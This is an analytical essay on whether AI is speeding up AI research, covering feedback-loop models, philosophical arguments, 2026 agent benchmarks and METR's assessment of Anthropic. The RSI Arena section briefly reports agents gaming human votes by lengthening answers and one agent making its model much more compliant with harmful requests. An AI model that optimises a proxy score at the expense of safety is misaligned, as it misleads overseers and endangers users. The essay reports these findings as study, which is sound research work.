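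In this model, more money or compute can speed up progress without changing *R*, because the company also reaches the harder problems sooner. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop has crossed the threshold, and a loop that has just crossed it may look ordinary.

The delay limits how fast the feedback can grow. If *R* is 1.2 and a gain takes six months to go round the loop, its effect needs at least 3.8 rounds to double, or almost two years. Adding researchers or compute cannot raise this limit unless it shortens the round. As with the TPU circuit, how soon the next generation can use an improvement matters as well as its size.

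Frontier hardness can end the acceleration. In Burtsev's main scenarios, *σ* rises steadily as AI approaches the limit of a research approach. The table shows how many years AI takes to reach broad competence, and how many more to reach a much higher level:

| Research gain, *a* | Highest *R* | Years to broad competence | Further years to the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
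| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values of *a* to show different kinds of behaviour, and took the 24 years from expert surveys only to set a timescale, so the results are useful for their pattern rather than as forecasts. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold still saves many years, and stronger feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one. In every case, *R* eventually falls below 1. A new scientific idea could then move the limit and start another burst of progress.

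The feedback can also run between companies. If each gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a similar gain at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measuring each company separately would miss this feedback. Nineteenth-century toolmakers improved in a similar way, with advances passing through customers in other industries.

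### Arguments from principle

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers stated the missing premise in Good's argument as a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns could defeat the argument.

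David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), thinks the gains from self-improvement would probably diminish. He cites evidence that ideas get harder to find, and adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in tasks such as playing chess. A defender of Chalmers can reply that steady improvement on one scale may be exponential on another. In chess ratings, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. This reply weakens Thorstad's examples but does not establish the proportionality thesis. He also seems right to demand that claims about growth speeding up over many generations rest on evidence about many generations.

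Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the rate of improvement as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance". Once the system does most of the work itself, each improvement adds to that effort and skill, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises at least as fast. *r* measures the same balance between the two. Bostrom gives reasons why the difficulty might be low at first, such as the chance to add hardware or absorb a library of existing knowledge, but a system can use up most of these advantages.

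In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. He pointed out that the brains of human ancestors grew only about three- or fourfold over several million years, under natural selection that was not getting vastly stronger. Yet humans can do far more than chimpanzees, so the returns to better brains do not seem to have shrunk sharply. This is good evidence that intelligence well above a chimpanzee's was not hard to reach. It is weaker evidence about what lies above human intelligence, or how much work AI researchers would have to do to get there.

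François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that people achieve so much because they inherit language, tools and knowledge from a whole civilisation. He thought a more capable brain would not get very far in isolation. He also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, but that its progress has been roughly steady despite huge growth in the number of scientists.

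In a reply to Chollet the same year, Yudkowsky argued that the brain must matter as well as the culture, because chimpanzees do not build civilisations. The comparison with science is also weaker than it looks, because a discovery in physics does not create more physicists, while more efficient AI software immediately lets a company run more AI researchers. Chollet's stronger point is that thinking alone may not be enough, since AI researchers would still need experiments, data and other people's discoveries. However, AI models already get a large part of human culture from their training data.

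The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had a different objection. He accepted that growth could become much faster, and his *Economics of the Singularity*, published that year, suggested that the world economy might one day double in a week to a month. But he thought innovation came from many small advances spread across many organisations, so a single project was unlikely to outrun everyone else. Burtsev's two laboratories fit this view quite well, because neither could accelerate without the other. Hanson's case would be weaker if most of the important advances came from a few companies that kept them secret.

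### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that an explosion would require a closed loop, gains that increase from one generation to the next, and no loss of efficiency. He expects all three conditions to fail, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

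His first reason is that agents do well when they have one score to improve, while the best researchers have to make many changes work together. He thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty in later training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a related limit in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. Because agents take the easiest improvements first, their early successes make later ones look easier than they are. When the easy improvements run out, spending more on agents brings much smaller gains.

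Lambert's second reason is that thousands of copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and people can supervise only so many of them. A researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about tasks that can be only partly divided among many workers. If a tenth of research depends on the judgement of a few people, no number of agents can make the whole process more than ten times faster. His third reason is that people will still decide who gets the money and compute, though he does not consider this a large source of friction.

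The essay relies on experience and examples, not measurements. The limit from Amdahl's law also stays fixed only while the human share of the work does not change. If models learned to do half of the tenth that humans still do, the maximum speedup would rise from ten times to twenty. Lambert doubts that they will learn this soon, because choosing a research direction means balancing many goals at once, with no single score to show which choice was right.

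## Tests of AI agents doing AI research on their own

Experiments can partly test Lambert's doubt about AI choosing research directions. During 2026, several groups working outside AI companies' development pipelines gave agents days to work and real computing budgets. Some of their tests measure how well an agent carries out an improvement someone else has specified, such as raising a model's score in mathematics. Others examine whether it can decide which ideas deserve an experiment, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up.

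Agents do well when the target is clear. In *RSIGym* (2026), six models tried to improve an AI system's scores on five benchmarks by changing its training data, training settings and scaffold. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had $500 to spend on each benchmark and closed an average of 48 per cent of the remaining gap in performance. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the system's score rose from 32 to 98 per cent.

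### Ten agents and one raw model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a broader task. Each agent ran on a different company's model, and all had to turn the same raw language model, from the chip company NVIDIA, into a useful assistant. The raw model had been pretrained, but it seldom answered coherently and did not stop where an answer should end.

Each agent had six days, $300 for its own model calls and 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. The instructions did not name a target benchmark.

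NVIDIA had already made its own assistant from the same raw model, which gave Huang and colleagues a reference. For each benchmark they calculated

progress = 100 × (agent's model − raw model) ÷ (reference − raw model).

If the raw model scored 20, the reference 60 and an agent's model 50, progress would be 75 per cent. Each agent's result is the median over 12 benchmarks.

All ten agents produced working assistants. The strongest agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed 76 per cent of the gap, and the weakest closed 32 per cent. The other eight closed between 35 and 57 per cent.

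The agents started after NVIDIA had done the expensive pretraining. NVIDIA had also shown that this raw model could reach the target by building its own assistant from it. All ten agents took their examples of good answers from public data sets, and most of their training methods came from published papers. Their closure was therefore low, even though they chose the data and wrote the training code themselves.

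The agents spent much of their time getting the training to run at all. One agent, GLM-5.3, gave up on a standard training program after seven hours and 39 test jobs and wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster. People had to step in when several agents reserved so much memory that other agents' jobs could not start on idle chips.

The agents were worse at deciding when they had finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, with 981 of its GPU-hours unused, because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written. Stopping early may not have hurt the model much, since people still preferred it to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

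### What people's votes rewarded

Huang and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of anonymous answers. NVIDIA's assistant came first with a rating of 1,182, ahead of the best agent's model at 1,161. People tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, and the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that had a winner. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the two models were level. NVIDIA's assistant ran with its reasoning mode off, so the comparison did not test it at its best.

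In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the corrected ratings, and the best benchmark result rose from 76 to 87 per cent. Some agents fixed real faults, such as unfinished answers and needless refusals. But one concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model towards longer answers. Gains in votes were not clearly related to gains on benchmarks, where the median change was only two points. The extra training time may also explain some of the improvement.

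One agent's model gained votes but became much more helpful with harmful requests, scoring 24.5 on a test of this, up from 2.6. The instructions had not mentioned safety. An agent that works towards one measure can easily damage something the measure leaves out.

The agents in RSI Arena trained a separate, smaller model, while the models that ran the agents stayed the same. Nobody asked the resulting assistants to train a successor, so RSI Arena did not test whether the next generation was better at building models.

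### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents problems with no score to raise. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was prepared for.

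Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate allowance for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded each agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
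| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The engineering went much better than the research. The agents repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed before the runs had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

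The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled those the original authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them when the results were poor. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

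The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds, the reviewer built into the scaffold never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later described. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never went back to try a different approach. Each left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can already judge research and only has to learn to act on its judgements.

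GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, also attempted the tables question. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a suitable set of real data, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. The failures were therefore probably not due to one model or scaffold.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply admit that they had found nothing. These problems matter less because the grades were not close to acceptance.

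### Testing judgement without testing programming

A poor research result can come from bad ideas or from bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes each experiment in words and interprets the result. The Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 for every model tested, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened.

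Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures only the last two, because each task sets the problem. Its eight tasks include work such as selecting training data, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked through the same Coder, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

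The benchmark then compares each model with the experts in two ways. The compute multiplier is how many times less computing a model needs than the experts to reach the same score. The performance multiplier compares their final scores on a scale where a simple solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

These can give very different pictures of the same model. Suppose an expert improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and a model goes through the same stages twice as fast:

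| Computing used (hours) | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The model matches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40, so its compute multiplier is 2. But its own final score is only 1.1, because it improves little in the remaining 20 hours.

In the real results, the compute multiplier rose much faster than the performance multiplier. The compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, released about nine months later. Over the same period, the performance multiplier rose only from 0.70 to 1.14. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear change of pace.

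The shorter doubling time matters more if a shortage of chips for experiments limits research, since a model with twice the multiplier gets twice as much out of each chip. The longer one is a better guide to how quickly the finished work is improving. The shorter figure is less certain as a long-term trend because it is based on less than a year of models. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

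Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score. In altered versions of four tasks, the Researcher knew that a hidden test existed but not how it worked, and had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and no human experts tried these versions, so their performance might have fallen as much. But the result is consistent with agents relying heavily on a clear score.

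None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72 per cent of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20 per cent followed a known recipe and 8 per cent modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to improve the results.

The experts were better than the AI agents at telling a real improvement from luck. Early on, the strongest of them measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and they ignored any later gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models on the benchmark, rarely repeated an experiment.

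### METR's wider set of tasks

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

METR is best known for its time horizon, which rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. In METR's first results, published in 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but the more recent trend is closer to every four months. METR's updated measure adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises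 an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is not closely related to AI research, but designing tests is a central part of it, because laboratories need tests to tell whether a new model is better than the last. The test-design result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human designs METR's staff would find useful.

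Measuring how well AI agents do research is difficult partly because it takes so much expert time. Someone has to do a task to find out how long it takes people, and a month-long task takes an expert a month. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so experts also have to read and grade each attempt. As models improve, the tasks that still distinguish between them are the ones that take the most expert time to set and grade.

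### One model, two kinds of test

Claude Opus 4.8, which produced the two rejected papers, was also tested on TasteVal. It used computing power slightly less efficiently than the best experts, with a multiplier of 0.84, and its final results were about as good as theirs. TasteVal and the paper-writing test are only roughly comparable, because they used different scaffolds and covered different subjects. Still, the model could design good experiments when it had a fixed problem and a score, but did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

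When a task has a clear score, the score both defines the goal and measures progress towards it. In an open-ended research programme, the researcher has to decide which weakness to work on, invent a test for it and notice when the whole approach is wrong. An agent could get very good at scored tasks and still need people for open-ended research.

The line between scored tasks and open-ended research is not always clear. A company can turn much of its research into tasks that can be scored, as people did for the self-editing agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and then give those tasks to agents. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If little of it does, agents with mediocre judgement could still speed up that progress a great deal.

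The other reply is that judgement is improving too. Both rejected papers came from a model with about a third of Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier, so the grades may already be out of date. Hiding the score cut the multipliers of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, which gives no sign that progress is slower on the messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, inside the company, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take people two to four hours doubled between March and October, to 46 per cent.

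Research taste could change the answer to whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues left it out when they estimated that AI's effect on research was still below the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn added it and found the loop would sustain itself for most of the values the economists consider plausible. But they assumed that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop would pass the threshold only under the more favourable values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

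Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figures into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which moved its median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. This result assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the abilities TasteVal measures, which is the assumption that most needs evidence. They describe the results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly that tests with mechanical scoring favour well-defined tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The shadow evaluations support his claim about the level of AI's ability, but they cannot show how fast that ability is changing until someone repeats them with newer models.

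In a direct test of recursion, each improved system does the next round of research. *RSI-Env* (2026) presents an environment that works this way and notes that RSIGym's published experiments did not. In some versions of the environment, the system has only an open-ended goal, with no benchmark results to guide it.

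## How far AI is speeding up work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Inside an AI company, experienced researchers choose the questions and correct the agents' mistakes, and the agents may run on models that nobody outside has tried. Agents that work alone for six days are therefore a poor guide to what happens there. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal records. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that its use of AI was probably the main reason. This is stronger evidence than a company's statements about itself, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting data before publication.

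### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

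The unreleased models' scores were especially useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who go by release dates would miss them, though Anthropic's staff were already using such models in their research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most employees got access to it. METR did not ask to try these models itself.

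In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers which ones depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster. The concern about helping other companies go faster is serious, but commercial sensitivity would also justify withholding evidence that was only commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which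 reason explains a given gap.

### Two years of progress in one

The public evidence rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At the later rate, the company makes roughly as much progress on the index in one year as it used to make in two.

METR gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure, but the real uncertainty is larger. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficult the test tasks are. A percentage score shows how many more tasks a new model solves, but not how much harder those tasks are. The harder they are compared with the tasks earlier models could solve, the bigger the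 improvement. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Anthropic had published estimates of its own in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares them with METR's:

| Estimate | Rate of progress, compared with the earlier rate |
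|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. These models also help show whether the change in Anthropic's pace is lasting. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. One discovery could cause a jump, while a lasting change needs a continuing cause. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the single jump. According to Brinsa, METR takes the more cautious view that they made a lasting change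 look more plausible.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which is based on models from all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading.

The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year added 12 points to the index instead of 10, a gain of 19 points would be about 1.6 times the normal rate instead of 1.9 times.

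METR limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks" because benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check. The rejected research papers and TasteVal's hidden scores suggested that agents rely heavily on such checks. A rate that has doubled on these tasks may have risen much less on open-ended ones. The index may also soon understate the change if agents take over more of the research and speed it up further.

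### Compute, hiring and AI

METR, which had seen the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More compute still helped Anthropic's models to improve. But tripling training compute every year, for example, would only explain why a company's models get better each year. Compute would have to grow faster than it used to in order to explain why they have started to get better twice as fast.

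Other causes are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tried far more.

Better methods, found mostly by people, could also have raised the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which Epoch AI attributed to the move to models that reason at length. A company can gain a great deal from such a method even if AI did not help find it.

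METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its guess is about 80 per cent. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change came from AI, so the 80 per cent deserves much less confidence than the finding on compute.

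The 80 per cent also applies only to the increase. Call the old rate of progress 1 and the new rate 2. The increase is 1, of which AI supplies 0.8, so without AI the rate would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplies the pace by

2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.7.

The same calculation would give about 1.2 if the true acceleration were 1.3 times, and about 2.1 if it were 3 times. Even if METR's percentage is correct, AI's own effect could be anything from a modest speedup to a doubling.

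Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish wrote in his post that METR had found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Twelve times faster at one's own job

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model helped them. The average in October was a factor of about 12, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may not show anything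 useful.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of other evidence.

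A separate METR (2026) survey, published the same month, shows how much the wording of questions can matter. The median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but when the questions were about the value of the work, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of the gap may come from tasks people would not have bothered to do without AI, such as making an extra chart or writing a small program to tidy up files. METR saw reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

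Cotra nevertheless argues that a large gain for individual researchers is just what a doubled pace would require. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better software. Suppose each supplied half of past progress. If compute grows as before, it still supplies 0.5 of the old rate. To bring the total to 2, software has to supply 1.5 instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. If software supplied two-thirds of past progress, it would need to go 2.5 times as fast.
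2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to grow by the square of the gain in software. Cotra allows for AI having caused only part of the acceleration and uses a range of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra estimates, it might have to be about 10 times.

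She means each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from having ten colleagues, who would get in one another's way.

An answer of 10 is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match is weaker support than it seems, because the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour counts for half. A software gain of 2.5 times would need only 3.7 times the labour if labour counted for 70 per cent, but about 21 times if it counted for 30 per cent. Economists disagree about how far labour can replace experiments, and nobody has published a measurement of this from inside Anthropic.

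### Anthropic's account of itself

By Anthropic's own account, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code raises researchers' total output. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, he found that output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. For example, if code and the rest of the job matter equally, and output is the square root of their product, then eight times the code with the same amount of everything else gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

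Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. His opinion is weakest on the value of the extra code. When code is easy to produce, people try ideas they would once have rejected after a few minutes' thought. A commenter on Kwa's post said this had happened with product ideas, and that more ideas were tested but good ones turned up about as often as before.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This measure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

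Anthropic gave a lower estimate of AI's effect on the overall pace of progress in public than in private. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

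The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a factor of 2 is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

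McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That analysis could add a lot if it includes the scores of successive internal models and the labour and compute used to develop each one.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has instead measured what tasks its agents can complete. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and on keeping AI systems under control.

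Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the usual forecasts are badly wrong. He tracks the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time in the company's real work. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than METR's time-horizon trend would predict. It also fell further behind the projections in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

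OpenAI's figures are better than a benchmark for judging how close agents are to working alone. They are less informative about how much agents help. Suppose a task takes a researcher 3 hours, that an agent succeeds at it 46 per cent of the time, as OpenAI estimated for October, and that instructing the agent and checking its result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time is then

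20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes,

compared with 180 without the agent. The researcher works about one and a half times as fast, although the agent fails more often than it succeeds.

Naam's figures and METR's finding could both be right, because a company can gain a lot of speed from unreliable agents as long as its staff catch the mistakes. If no one checked the agents' work, the 54 per cent of failures would matter much more, because later work would build on them. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail than OpenAI. His argument therefore counts mainly against forecasts that agents will soon do long projects alone, and only weakly against METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving now.

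### What a doubled rate says about the loop

Anthropic was hiring and adding compute throughout the period, so METR's result does not show whether the loop would sustain itself if staff and compute stayed fixed.

A doubled rate that lasts is still informative, because it takes more and more help from AI to maintain. In the simplest model, where *r* is the return to research effort, software improves at a steady pace only if research effort keeps growing. Suppose effort normally triples each year through hiring and new chips. To double the pace of software progress and keep it there, effort has to grow ninefold a year, whatever the value of *r*. AI has to make up the difference:

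| Time since the pace doubled | Research effort without AI | Effort needed | How many times AI must multiply effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 162 | 18 |

If Anthropic's pace doubled in October 2025 and stayed at that level, and AI was the cause, then AI's contribution must have grown about threefold in the year since. But AI probably caused only part of the early acceleration, so its contribution may have started smaller and grown faster.

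But a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still hold a doubled pace while outside inputs are growing. METR's main figure also compares two average rates, so it could be 1.9 whether the pace doubled and then levelled off or was still climbing in October. Only a pace that was still climbing would suggest that the feedback was getting stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold is a gain in research effort of about 15 per cent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doubles effort in five points. In the staff polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice as much benefit from the best internal model as from Mythos 5. The polls would therefore put the loop above the threshold if the two models are less than five points apart, and below it if they are further apart. Emoji votes are weak evidence, so neither result would settle much, but controlled measurements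 of the same two quantities would.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no sign of a serious shortage of new algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data, so it sees a significant risk of further acceleration. METR is not confident in this result, and its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned more details. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, which makes this finding one of the hardest for outsiders to judge.

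### Shorter forecasts, and reasons for doubt

METR's assessment persuaded several forecasters that full automation of AI research could come sooner than they had thought. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, with each gain in AI's abilities speeding up the next, she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most researchers outside the companies, including the team behind *AI 2027*, had projected a later date.

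Mowshowitz likewise wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He barely changed his own forecast, because he had expected a result like METR's. But he reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's central estimate is right, that is evidence that informed outsiders had been too cautious about 2026. Greenblatt's prediction would still be almost exactly correct if the true speedup is at the low end of METR's range.

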